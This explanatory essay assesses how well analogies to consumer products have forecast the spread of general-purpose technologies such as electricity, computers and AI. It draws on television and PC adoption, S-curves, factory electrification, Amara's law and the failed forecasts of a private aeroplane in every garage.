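# How well consumer-technology analogies have predicted the course of general-purpose technologies

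## What a technology analogy claims and how to check it

A technology analogy is a prediction that a new technology will develop much as an older one did. People have likened the aeroplane to the car, the internet to television and artificial intelligence (AI) to the personal computer. The older technology is the source of the analogy, and the newer one is its target. A product analogy is one whose source is a familiar consumer product.

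Suppose a forecaster in 1982 had predicted that the home computer would spread through American households as fast as black-and-white television had. Television is the source of the analogy, the home computer is the target, and the feature carried over is the speed of household adoption. In *When Media Are New*, a study of how people take up electronic media, John Carey and Martin Elton found that television reached half of US homes in 1955, eight years after the public could readily buy it. The forecaster would therefore have expected half of US homes to have a computer in 1990, eight years after 1982. In late 1997, fewer than half had a personal computer.

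The forecast missed because computer prices did not fall the way television prices had. Radio, black-and-white television and colour television each reached half of homes when a set cost a little under two weeks of household income. For a long time, computer makers kept prices up and offered a better machine each year instead, and computers passed half of homes only after their average price fell below $1,000. A forecaster who expected computers to spread at television's pace was therefore also assuming, probably without noticing, that their prices would follow a similar path.

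The forecast depends heavily on the source chosen. The same forecaster would have allowed nine years starting from radio, seventeen from colour television, and nearly seventy from the telephone, which arrived in the late 1870s and reached half of US homes in 1946. All of these products succeeded, which is why people think of them as sources. Forecasters who use them therefore tend to assume success without saying so, although Carey and Elton cite an estimate that over 90% of new consumer products fail.

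### Products and general-purpose technologies

Several of the best-known targets are what economists call general-purpose technologies, rather than products like the television set. People use these technologies across most of the economy, and the technologies keep improving and prompt further inventions in the fields that use them. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set out these criteria in *General Purpose Technologies* (1992), with the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor as their main cases.

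Their account of the electric motor shows how the criteria fit together. Electric motors supplied under 5% of the installed horsepower in US manufacturing at the start of the twentieth century and over 80% by 1930, while electricity got cheaper and the motors got better. Factories gained more than cheaper power. A steam engine drove its machines through belts and shafts, so managers had to put the machines that needed the most power close to the engine. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the factory to suit the work, though the firms using the motors had to work out the new layout themselves.

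*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the light bulb with the dynamo, which generates electricity. Better lighting raised output per hour as workplaces installed it. Once they all had it, that growth stopped, though output per hour stayed at the higher level. The dynamo led users to new products and new ways of organising work, each of which brought further growth, often after a long delay.

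General-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree, since most technologies have each of the three properties to some extent, as Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) point out in *General Purpose Technologies*. A technology can also become general-purpose over time. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey judge that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, but they leave open when it changed. They add that the computer and the internet became general-purpose technologies by surprise, since their inventors had specific uses in mind. Someone who drew a product analogy for the computer in 1950 was therefore not obviously wrong about what it was then, but was wrong to assume it would stay that way.

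Television is hard to classify. It reached 98% of US households, improved a great deal, and gave rise to video recorders and cable channels, but it was not used in nearly every industry. Most factories and farms could have managed without television sets, while none could have managed for long without electricity. Bekar and colleagues mention television sets only as one of the many things that electricity powers. Baily and colleagues list sixteen general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to the internet, and include the computer but not television.

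The case that AI is a general-purpose technology rests on the same criteria. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2018), in *Deep learning, deep change?*, used research papers to track deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, and found that it had grown rapidly, spread into new fields and influenced work there. In 2025, Calvino, Haerle and Liu, in *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, and Baily and colleagues separately concluded that generative AI, which produces text, images or code, shows all three properties. The later studies carry more weight because they also consider businesses, while research papers are a narrow measure of use across an economy.

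The aeroplane is a borderline general-purpose technology. It has essentially one use, transport, and Bekar and colleagues count it only under the wider of their two definitions, which accepts a single use if most of the economy relies on it. Findings about product analogies for aircraft are therefore less direct evidence about general-purpose technologies than findings about analogies for computers.

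### Measuring how far a technology has spread

Diffusion is the spread of a technology over time among people, households or firms. Penetration is the share of possible users who own or use it at a given date. For a product that succeeds, penetration usually follows an S-curve, climbing slowly, then fast, then levelling off at a ceiling that may be well below 100%. Cable television levelled off at about two-thirds of US households.

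Take an invented town of 1,000 homes and an appliance that 900 of them will eventually buy.

| Year | Homes buying that year | Homes owning | Penetration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 6 | 4 | 17 | 1.7% |
| 7 | 21 | 38 | 3.8% |
| 8 | 62 | 100 | 10% |
| 9 | 120 | 220 | 22% |
| 11 | 200 | 600 | 60% |
| 13 | 100 | 850 | 85% |
| 15 | 10 | 900 | 90% |

Take-off is the point after which growth sustains itself and the makers are unlikely to withdraw the product. Here it comes in year seven, when the number of buyers jumps from 4 to 21. The early figures are based on a real average. In *Will It Ever Fly?*, Golder and Tellis (1997) studied new household durables and found that sales typically jumped by over 400% at take-off. For 16 kinds of product that appeared after the Second World War, take-off came on average six years after launch, at 1.7% penetration. For products from before the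 war, it took 18 years.

A forecaster who drew a straight line through sales up to the end of year six would predict about 40 owners in year 15, when there were actually 900. A forecaster two years later, who saw ownership multiply by 2.6 in a single year and assumed that rate would continue, would predict over 1,800 owners by year 11, in a town with 1,000 homes. The same curve can produce a forecast that is far too low or one that is impossibly high, depending on when the forecaster looks at it. Golder and Tellis report that managers mostly made the first mistake, as their sales forecasts tended to show linear growth.

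Forecasters often write the S-curve as a logistic function,

$$P(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-b(t - t_0)}}$$

where $M$ is the ceiling, $t_0$ is the year in which penetration reaches half the ceiling, and $b$ sets the speed. The time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling is $\ln 81 / b$, or about $4.4/b$ years. In *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, a study of 31 consumer durables, the average $b$ is about 0.48, which works out at roughly nine years. A product that reached 5% of homes in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years, and $b$ rose by about 0.09 per decade. That trend alone is a problem for analogies, since an old source will tend to make a new target look slow.

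A forecaster who uses an analogy to predict pace in effect borrows $M$ and $b$ from the source and guesses $t_0$. Users of the Bass model, which separates buyers prompted by advertising from buyers prompted by earlier buyers, borrow in much the same way. The guess at $t_0$ is the weakest part. Carey and Elton know of no credible technique for estimating when a product will take off, or whether it will.

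Penetration also depends on whether a survey asks about owning a technology or using it, and how often. In the invented town, 600 homes own the appliance in year 11. If 450 of them switched it on in the past month and 150 use it every day, penetration could correctly be reported as 60%, 45% or 15%. Real gaps between ownership and use can be as wide. When video recorders were at their most popular, only about one in five US households that owned one used it to record anything. In 2003, 9% of US households had a television set that could show high-definition pictures, but most of those sets were showing ordinary DVDs.

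Adoption figures depend on who is counted as much as on whether adoption means using or owning something. PPC Land, in *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, reported that about 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in late 2024, while 8% of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used any kind of AI in 2023. Both figures are now old, but comparing figures for different populations can still mislead. Comparing the first figure with the share of homes that once owned a personal computer, for example, sets people who may have tried a free service against families who had spent a large part of a month's income or more.

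### Scoring a prediction

A stranger can check whether a prediction came true only if it specifies a definite target, a measure, a population and a date. Old forecasts often lack at least one of these. Sony released its Betamax video recorder in 1975 and later lost the market to the rival VHS format. Carey and Elton observe that an optimistic forecast for video recorders made in 1975 could prove fairly accurate or wildly wrong, depending on whether the forecaster meant all formats or only Sony's.

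Predictions of the form "within twenty years of its arrival" are also difficult to check because someone must decide when the technology arrived. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the arrival to when a technology reaches 1% penetration in the median industry, which gives 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. But Thomas Edison's power station in New York opened in 1882, and a mainframe computer predicted the winner of the 1952 US presidential election. The choice of start date can easily shift a deadline by a decade or two.

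Uncertainty about whether a product will succeed can also make a good forecast look wrong. A forecaster might give a product an 80% chance of succeeding and expect sales of 100 units if it does and none if it fails. She could publish 100, which ignores the chance of failure, or 80, which allows for it. If the product then sells 100 units, the second figure will look 20% too low, even though she estimated its sales correctly. Few published forecasts state the probability of failure separately, so small misses deserve little attention.

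A prediction that passes these tests gets a verdict on each of three outcomes: pace (how fast the technology spread), capability (what it could do) and social impact (what it changed). The verdict can be "too high", "too low", "about right" or "error of kind". An error of kind means that the forecaster had the wrong use in mind, so "too high" and "too low" don't describe the mistake. "About right" means that someone who relied on the forecast would have made much the same decision knowing the real figure. If the forecaster said nothing about an outcome, there is no verdict on it.

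The 1982 forecaster was too high on pace and made no prediction about capability or social impact. High-definition television shows why these outcomes need separate verdicts. Carey and Elton collected six forecasts from the late 1980s of how it would spread. Two were far too high, and one was only slightly too low, so it was about right on pace. But the forecasters presumably expected people to buy the sets to watch high-definition broadcasts, and most early owners were watching DVDs. Even the best of the six forecasts therefore seems wrong on capability, because it mistook what the sets would be used for. Social impact is the hardest of the three to judge because it seldom has a unit of measurement, so verdicts on it deserve less confidence than verdicts on pace.

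The first step is to find out what the forecaster actually said. Carey and Elton recall an expert who forecast in the early 1970s that long-distance telephony would be ten times cheaper by 1980. He meant only the trunk lines between exchanges. Others soon applied his figure to the price of a whole call, which also covered local lines and switching, and so turned a reasonable prediction into nonsense. The best-known bad forecast about mobile phones is also unclear. McKinsey reportedly told AT&T in the 1980s that there would be 900,000 subscribers by 2000. Carey and Elton call this the total market in one chapter and the worldwide market in another, then compare it with the 106 million subscribers in the United States alone. The forecast was far too low on either reading, but the size of the error depends on which one is right.

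Selective memory distorts the record further. People prefer to repeat spectacularly wrong predictions about technologies that everybody now owns, because these need no explaining. This favours predictions that were too low. Carey and Elton found that most of the published forecasts they examined for new media were too high. Six forecasts from the 1980s for videotex, an early service that sent pages of text down telephone lines, had a median of about 9 million US subscriber households in 1990, but the actual number was about 1 million. Few people quote those forecasts today because few remember videotex. Forecasts that companies commission for themselves mostly stay private, and managers have little reason to publicise the ones behind a failed product.

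A list of fifty bad predictions doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows whether they came from sixty predictions or six thousand. To calculate one, a compiler has to choose a set of sources and years before looking at the outcomes, then count every prediction in that set, including the dull ones that came true.

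## Why products and general-purpose technologies may spread differently

Even without a fair count of old forecasts, economic theory gives reasons to expect product analogies to go wrong for general-purpose technologies, and it often suggests the direction of the error. A family can watch a new television the evening they buy it, but a firm that buys a general-purpose technology usually gains little until someone invents something else to go with it.

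Bresnahan and Trajtenberg developed this idea in the 1995 version of their paper on general-purpose technologies. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes their description of such technologies as opening up opportunities rather than offering finished solutions. When the technology improves, research in the fields that use it becomes more productive, a mechanism Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call "innovational complementarities." For example, a better microchip makes it worth designing a better machine tool around the chip. Each new product of that kind widens the market for chips, which gives chip makers a reason to improve them again.

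The process can also stall. Klinger and colleagues point out that rapid change makes a technology's course hard to predict, so possible users may wait, and so may the people who could supply them with skills and equipment. Nobody then makes the complementary investment in new equipment, skills and ways of working that the technology needs before it becomes productive. Helpman and Trajtenberg, in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, built a model of economic growth on this dependence. In their model, each new general-purpose technology starts a two-phase cycle. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall in the first phase, and growth starts in earnest only in the second, once enough complementary inputs exist. The first phase may look even worse in official figures because much of the investment is intangible and often goes unmeasured, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson note in a passage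 reprinted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019).

Refrigerators kept food cold from the first day, and their owners mostly went on using them for that. A forecaster who expects a general-purpose technology to follow the same pattern will probably expect too much of it early on and too little later.

### The electric motor in the factory

The standard historical case is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David used in his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* to explain why computers seemed to do so little for productivity. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) gives the fullest account of what happened on the factory floor.

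A factory's steam engine or water wheel drove shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts connected the machines to the shafts, so the machines had to stand in parallel rows. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and if a shaft broke, a whole room stopped work.

Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a motor probably drove factory machinery for the first time the following year. Reliable motors of more than one horsepower arrived in 1885. At first, factory owners replaced their engines with electric motors and changed little else. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the new motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they had replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. This made sense where cheap power could be brought from a distance, as at Taftville, which got its electricity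 from a dam upriver. Otherwise the gain was small. The engineer Louis Bell reported in 1891 that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for factories that needed little power, while large plants still did better with a large steam engine.

In the 1890s, some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning 5,260 feet of shafting, an average of about 120 feet each. A foreman could stop one group without stopping the rest, and factories that made this change typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power was about 0.5 to 3% of a finished product's cost, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

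The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor and can stand wherever the work needs it. Once the shafts had gone, overhead cranes could travel anywhere, the lighting improved, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a room. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 as showing that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the owners' estimates, given at engineering meetings, and probably came from the more successful conversions. Even if they were heavily exaggerated, the gains would still be much larger than a saving of under 1%. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the shafts.

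If the advantages were this clear by 1901, it may seem odd that unit drive became the most common arrangement only around the 1920s. Much of the delay was complementary investment:

- Toolmakers had to redesign their machines. In 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models for individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend.
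- Factories needed more motor capacity, often five to seven times as much as for group drive, because each motor had to cope with its own machine's heaviest load.
- Power companies had to grow. In 1909, factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves, but by 1919 they bought the power for 57% of it.
- Architects and engineers had to learn to design the new factories, working out the details for many industries and places.

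In the extracts from his 1990 article quoted in Pethokoukis's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (2023), David argues that factories electrified slowly mainly because it didn't pay to scrap steam-era plants that still worked. Damron's *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) tested this kind of explanation with records of individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, and found that earlier investments did keep established manufacturers from taking full advantage of electricity. This evidence is valuable because the manuscript records of the national manufacturing census no longer exist, so earlier writers had to rely on industry totals and engineers' testimony.

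Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how long the whole process took. He reconstructed the last column from the engineering press because nobody collected statistics on how factories arranged their motors.

| Year | Motors' share of power for driving machinery | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | What motors mostly drove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | the old shafts |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | old shafts, and some groups of machines |
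| 1909 | 25% | 167 | groups of machines |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | groups, and increasingly single machines |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | single machines |

By David and Wright's measure, which compares output with labour and capital together, manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

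Electricity was probably only one of the common causes of the surge. Mass immigration from Europe stopped during the First World War, and laws of 1921 and 1924 kept it from resuming. Industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices after 1920 than ten years earlier, and firms hired more carefully and kept their workers longer. David and Wright argue that electrification and this change in the labor market reinforced each other. They also find that the industries that electrified most got more additional output from their capital. This supports a role for motors but doesn't separate their effect from that of other changes progressive firms were making at the time.

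David argued in 1990 that computers were at an early point on a path similar to electricity's. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David replied that an observer in 1900 was as far from Edison's light bulb of 1879 as his own readers were from the memory chip of 1969. In 1900, only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors drove few factory machines. Anyone who judged electricity by its effects then would have badly underrated it.

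### Five ways a product analogy can fail

An analogy to a product usually assumes that the technology will be used as the product is. Edison's company sold electricity mainly for lighting, and encouraged factories to buy motors partly because motors would use its generators during the day. An observer in 1882 who compared the network to gas lighting would have described the business reasonably well but missed electricity's use in factories. Similarly, a forecaster who treats the internet as a new kind of television will expect people to want content more than conversation. Such forecasts are wrong about what kinds of things the technology can do, and they usually underestimate its social impact because the uses they leave out also affect society.

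In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) distinguish between the range of a technology's users and the variety of its uses, which helps to show when this failure is likely. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together, so a forecaster who knew that one use would have known most of what mattered. Electricity had both a wide range of users and a wide variety of uses. Armies and navies alone used it for searchlights, wireless telegraphy, submarine propulsion and aiming guns. An analogy that assumes a fixed use should therefore mislead forecasters only a little about something like the screw, but much more about something like electricity.

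Forecasters also tend to hold price and quality constant, or to assume that they will change as they did for the technology used as the analogy. Bell's cost comparison in 1891 was sound, but a forecaster who relied on it would have predicted that motors would be used only in small workshops. Then steam turbines made power stations cheaper to run at large scale, and alternating current let them serve distant customers. Power companies' rates fell substantially in real terms after about 1914.

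Errors from this source can run either way. A forecast predicts too slow a spread if the target's price falls faster than the forecaster assumes, and too fast a spread if the price falls more slowly, as happened when television was used to predict the spread of home computers. For general-purpose technologies, which by definition keep improving, the first error seems more likely over long periods. Ben-Ishai, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity*, note that computing power has doubled roughly every 18 months for decades, while cars and trains have never improved at such a rate for so long. Doubling every 18 months multiplies performance by about 1,000 in 15 years. Somebody who expected computers to improve as cars did would have greatly underestimated their capability, even with an accurate idea of what computers were for.

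Users' needs can change as well. The alternating-current motor was smaller, simpler and cheaper than the direct-current motor, but its speed could not easily be varied. In 1901 many engineers thought this would hold it back until somebody solved the problem. Over the next few years the drawback came to matter less, mostly because factories bought more specialised machines, each of which needed only a narrow range of speeds.

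The third assumption is that the new technology will replace the old one. Odlyzko's *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives railways and horses as a counter-example. Supporters and opponents of the railway both expected it to do away with the horse, but the number of horses grew, and in Britain it did not peak until 1905. Trains were cheap and fast between stations, but people and goods still had to get to the station, so more rail traffic required more horses. The railways also used horses to move wagons around their yards.

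Economists call two things substitutes if more of one means less of the other, and complements if they grow together. Odlyzko argues that for two centuries forecasters have repeatedly and wrongly predicted that better communication would reduce travel. He gives no figures for this and seems to have written before the 2020 pandemic moved much office work into homes, so the example of horses is stronger.

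The spread of electric motors, which were replacing steam engines on the factory floor, also created a large new market for steam engines to generate electricity. In 1899, water power supplied 85% of manufacturers' own generating capacity, and steam less than 10%. By 1909, Devine reports, steam capacity had grown nearly a hundredfold and made up 71% of the total.

The horse and the steam engine both eventually lost their place, so the assumption of replacement was partly a mistake about timing. It also distorts the forecast for the new technology, because a forecaster who thinks of the railway as a faster stagecoach will treat existing coach traffic as the upper limit and underestimate the railway's eventual use.

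Consumer products usually have their effect soon after purchase, as when a new lamp lights a room, but the effect of a general-purpose technology can come much later. Electric motors went from under 5% of factory drive power in 1899 to 53% in 1919, while output per hour rose by 28%. Over the next ten years, the motors' share rose by half as much, but output per hour rose by 72%. A forecaster who judged motors the same way as consumer products, by their sales, would have expected most of the gains before 1919 and overestimated the short-run impact. If the forecaster then concluded that the technology was overrated, the next forecast would have been too low.

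The last failure is to draw only on products that succeeded. Carey and Elton give the example of a product with an 80% chance of selling 100 units, which has an expected demand of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Suppose ten such products go on sale, and eight sell 100 units each while two sell none. A forecaster who predicted 100 for each is right about eight products, but her total of 1,000 is 25% above the 800 units sold. A forecaster who predicted 80 for each gets the total right but every individual product wrong.

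Which forecaster looks better depends on which products people remember. If people forget the two failures, the first forecaster appears faultless and the second appears 20% too cautious every time, although a shopkeeper could have used the second's forecasts to order the right total. Publishing both the chance of success and the expected demand if the product succeeds would be more useful.

An 80% chance of success is also generous. Carey and Elton cite an estimate that implies nine in ten new consumer products fail. If so, expected demand in the example is 10 units, and a forecast based on a successful product is ten times too high. *When Media Are New* records that in 1998 Wall Street analysts agreed on a forecast of 30 million satellite telephone subscribers by 2006. The company that launched the service went bankrupt in 1999, and in 2006 there were about half a million users. Forecasters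 have few such cases to learn from because, according to Carey and Elton, the people responsible for failures often try to hide the evidence.

Ben-Ishai and colleagues list blockchain, nanotechnology and the internet of things as candidate general-purpose technologies that have so far proved limited in generality. Anyone who likens a new technology to electricity is choosing the most successful member of the class, and will probably overestimate all three outcomes unless she allows for the chance that the technology will stay narrow in its uses.

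### Amara's law

These failures skew predictions in different directions, but two of them, treating purchase as impact and fixing the use in advance, together suggest a pattern of expecting too much soon and too little later. The same pattern is described by the saying usually called Amara's law, that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, an American engineer who led the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation in California. It is unclear when he first said it, but in *Libraries of the Future* (1965) the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider was already repeating a modern maxim that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

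*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) describes a related idea, "technological presbyopia", named after the long-sightedness that comes with age. Enthusiasts see a technology's distant future clearly but overlook the obstacles on the way there. When the early results disappoint, other observers dismiss the technology altogether. This agrees with Amara's law that people expect too much in the short run, but differs on the long run, which David's enthusiasts judge correctly and only the disappointed sceptics underestimate.

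The history of the factory motor partly supports both versions. By 1904, most engineers who discussed the matter believed that individual motors would eventually drive nearly all large tools, and one, G. S. Dunn, was confident that even very small machines would soon have them. They were right about the eventual outcome, but Dunn expected it a decade or more too early, which fits David's account. But many factories had bought their first motors because salesmen promised lower coal bills, and only later discovered the much larger gains in output. Those buyers had underestimated the long-run effect, which is consistent with Amara's law.

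As usually stated, the law is very hard to refute, because it doesn't say how long the short run lasts. If a technology disappoints, its supporters can always reply that the long run hasn't arrived. A fair test would need:

- forecasts by the same people about the same technology at two or more stated horizons, say five years and twenty-five
- one measure for all horizons, such as penetration or output per hour
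- a set of technologies chosen before anyone knew which would succeed

If the law is right, five-year forecasts should be mostly too high and twenty-five-year forecasts mostly too low. It would lose support if the long-range forecasts were also too high, as they must be for products that disappear. It would also lose support if the short-range forecasts were too low, as the straight-line sales forecasts that Golder and Tellis describe usually were at take-off. The average error across all horizons can't settle the question by itself, because the high and low errors could cancel out even if the law were true.

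Even a positive result would need careful reading, because an S-curve can by itself produce the pattern of early overestimates and later underestimates. In the invented town, 900 homes eventually buy an appliance. A forecaster who knows that 900 homes will own one by year 15, and assumes steady growth of 60 homes a year, predicts 360 owners in year 6, when there are 17, and 540 in year 9, when there are 220. For year 13, she predicts 780, when there are 850.

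This forecaster fits Amara's law without underestimating the technology. Telling her apart from someone who has missed the technology's importance requires checking whether the long-range forecasts are still too low after the curve has levelled off. The theory of complementary investment predicts that long-range forecasts for general-purpose technologies will often still be too low at that point, because users keep inventing applications that no early forecaster included.

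### The case for analogies

There is also a strong argument for analogies, which is that they provide a base rate, or how often or how quickly similar things have happened before. Reasoning from a technology's properties can show that it is useful, but seldom how long people will take to adopt it. Past cases can at least give a range. Without them, a forecaster would have no grounds for expecting take-off to come closer to six years after launch than to one or thirty.

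In the late 1980s, firms were spending heavily on computers that improved every year, but productivity growth in the United States was poor. The statistics might have been wrong, or enthusiasts might have oversold the computer. The history of the dynamo suggested a third explanation, that it was too early to tell. David had argued this since 1989, and American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. Pethokoukis considers him prescient, which seems fair for the direction of the forecast. But David gave no date and warned that a revival was not guaranteed, so a strict scorer could give him only partial credit.

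David drew his analogy from another general-purpose technology, the electric motor, rather than from a consumer product, which avoids several of the five problems. He could see from the motor's history that buying a technology is not the same as benefiting from it, so he did not have to assume that it was for computers. But an analogy with a general-purpose technology can also mislead. When American factories moved from water power to steam, mostly before 1870, they kept the same shafts and belts and changed little besides the power source. That was the most recent precedent in 1885, and a factory owner who reasoned from it would have concluded that a motor was just another way to turn the shafts.

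How closely the two histories match also depends on the measure. On a broad measure, electrification ran slower than computerisation. David estimates that motors took 25 years to go from about 0.5% to 38% of factory drive, while computers took 18 years to make the same move as a share of the services that firms get from their equipment. He then counts instead only the motors that drove tools and machines inside factories, which grew by about 26% a year from 1899 to 1914, almost exactly the rate for computers. He has a good reason, since these were the motors that raised productivity, but someone who wanted the two histories to look different could have stopped at the first measure. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that industries adopted electricity more broadly than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

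A base rate drawn from one case also depends heavily on the dates chosen. By Jovanovic and Rousseau's dating, electricity arrived in 1894, and the surge in factory productivity began 25 years later, in 1919. If information technology arrived in 1971, the same interval gives a forecast of 1996, very close to when growth sped up. Starting instead from the light bulb of 1879 and the memory chip of 1969, the pairing David used in 1990, gives an interval of 40 years and a forecast of 2009, more than a decade late. The first pairing gives the better forecast, but economists worked out its dates only afterwards, and nobody in 1990 could have known which pairing to choose.

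## Aircraft, television and telephones predicted from earlier products

It should be easier to predict one consumer product from another than to predict a general-purpose technology, since consumer products need little complementary investment.

Schnaars (2009), in *Forecasting the future of technology by analogy*, traced two of the twentieth century's longest-running attempts to forecast one technology from another. He concluded that, in those cases, analogy misdirected forecasters more than it helped them gauge demand. His choice of cases probably made that conclusion more likely. People stop making a forecast once it comes true, so the analogies they repeat for decades tend to be those whose predicted outcome has not happened.

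### An aeroplane in every garage

For about half a century, Americans expected to own family aeroplanes. In 1898, five years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, *Scientific American* ran an article on mechanical flight titled "The Horseless Carriage of the Next Generation". In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Winged Gospel*, the historian Joseph Corn explains that people had seen horse-drawn vehicles give way to electric streetcars, then bicycles and then the Model T Ford within one lifetime, so they took the private aeroplane to be the next step. In 1909, according to American Heritage's *An Airplane In Every Garage*, Alexander Graham Bell thought the "aerial motor car" would arrive soon.

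In about 1930, Charles Coolidge Parlin, a market researcher at the Curtis Publishing Company, predicted that there would be 250,000 privately owned aeroplanes in ten years and a million in fifteen. He made the forecast after a six-month flying survey of the country and considered it conservative. Time magazine reported that he had toured the car industry sixteen years earlier and correctly forecast its mergers, its used-car crises and the collapse of many manufacturers.

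*One Million Planes*, an Auckland newspaper article from July 1930 reproduced by Papers Past, explained the calculation. Curtis's researchers expected 2,750,000 Americans to have incomes above £1,000 a year by 1945. They subtracted 40% for age, health and other reasons, which left 1,650,000 possible buyers, and assumed that half would buy. That gave 825,000 planes, and sales to businesses, airlines and flying clubs would bring the total to about a million. For comparison, the newspaper noted that the number of cars in use had grown from 8,000 in 1900 to 1,625,000 in 1915.

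Americans had 9,218 personal aircraft in operation at the end of 1930, according to the Aircraft Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945). If that number had grown as fast as the number of cars did, it would have reached about 1.9 million by 1945, so Parlin was indeed conservative by that standard. The actual number was 17,253 at the end of 1940 and 21,212 at the end of 1944. The war cut civil aircraft production from 6,844 in 1941 to 985 in 1942, so his ten-year forecast is a fairer test, and it was more than 14 times too high. He probably went wrong in assuming that half of the healthy and prosperous would buy. That may have been a sensible assumption for cars, but nothing about aeroplanes in 1930 supported it.

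Eugene Vidal, head of the federal Bureau of Air Commerce, which regulated and promoted flying, thought price was the obstacle to wider ownership of aeroplanes. In November 1933 he announced that the government would spend half a million dollars on a "poor man's airplane", an all-metal craft that would seat two or three people and sell for $700, about the price of a Pontiac. By Corn's account, that was $300 to $500 less than any aeroplane then on the market. The metal alone would have cost $360. American manufacturers built 5,467 personal aircraft from 1933 to 1937, but the Aircraft Industries Association counted only three that cost less than $1,000, even without an engine.

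Vidal based his case for demand on a survey of some 34,000 licensed pilots, student fliers and mechanics. They liked the idea but were not typical car drivers. Lawyers at the public works agency blocked the money, arguing that there was nothing public about private planes. Vidal instead ordered prototypes of a "safety plane" from five small builders.

The comparison with cars also influenced aircraft design, not always for the better. Fred Weick, a government engineer, designed a plane called the Ercoupe that the pilot turned with a steering wheel, without rudder pedals. Beginners loved it. But if a gust lifted one wing during a landing, the pilot could not level the plane without also turning it, which could be fatal near the ground. Weick's spin-resistant design and three-wheeled landing gear lasted, but the simplified controls were a fad. Vidal's bureau also bought an autogyro, a forerunner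 of the helicopter, that could drive on roads. It cruised there at 25 miles an hour, half the speed a Ford sedan could easily maintain.

Expectations rose further during the Second World War. In 1945 the *Saturday Evening Post* published a study that predicted between 3 and 15 million personal planes after the war. The Civil Aeronautics Administration expected between 400,000 and 2 million within ten years of the war's end. Surveys encouraged these forecasts as much as the analogy with the car did. In one study, 43.5% of professional and business people expected to own a plane. The Personal Aircraft Council, a manufacturers' group, also used the analogy to lobby the government to rewrite the rules for private planes along the lines of those for cars.

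The American Historical Association's *Will There Be a Plane in Every Garage?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers, gave a more careful assessment. It described buying a plane as a lot like buying a car, except that a fault the buyer missed might kill him. It also noted that a plane could take its owner from St. Louis to Buffalo but, unlike a car, could not take him to work, his wife to the grocery store or the children to school.

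The American Historical Association estimated that a $2,000 plane, flown 100 hours a year for seven years, would cost at least $9,000, enough to buy and run three or four good cars. That sum probably counts much of the purchase price twice, because the Aircraft Industries Association's breakdown for a similar plane already includes $200 a year for depreciation. Without the double counting, the total is about $7,700, or roughly three cars. A weekend flier got poor value because $838 of the $1,015 annual cost in the breakdown went on hangar rent, insurance and depreciation, which stayed the same however much the owner flew.

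Owners kept a plane for three and a half years on average, about half its useful life. Before the war, many had given up flying because upkeep cost too much, the trip to and from the airport took too long, and flying was less useful than they had hoped. Predictions reported in the pamphlet ranged from 20,000 to 450,400 private planes within five or ten years of the war, and the lowest was below the number already in operation.

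In 1946 Americans bought 33,254 personal planes, five times as many as in any earlier year. That May, the Aircraft Industries Association's *Planes* (1946) reported that more than 250,000 people held pilot certificates but only 32,900 planes were privately owned, and predicted a tremendous increase once the country had enough airports. This argument about complementary investment was plausible. But sales fell by half in 1947 and by half again in 1948, while household appliances went on selling well, so a general slump can't explain the drop. In the early 1980s there were still fewer than 100,000 personal aircraft, less than a quarter of the lowest figure the Civil Aeronautics Administration had forecast for the mid-1950s.

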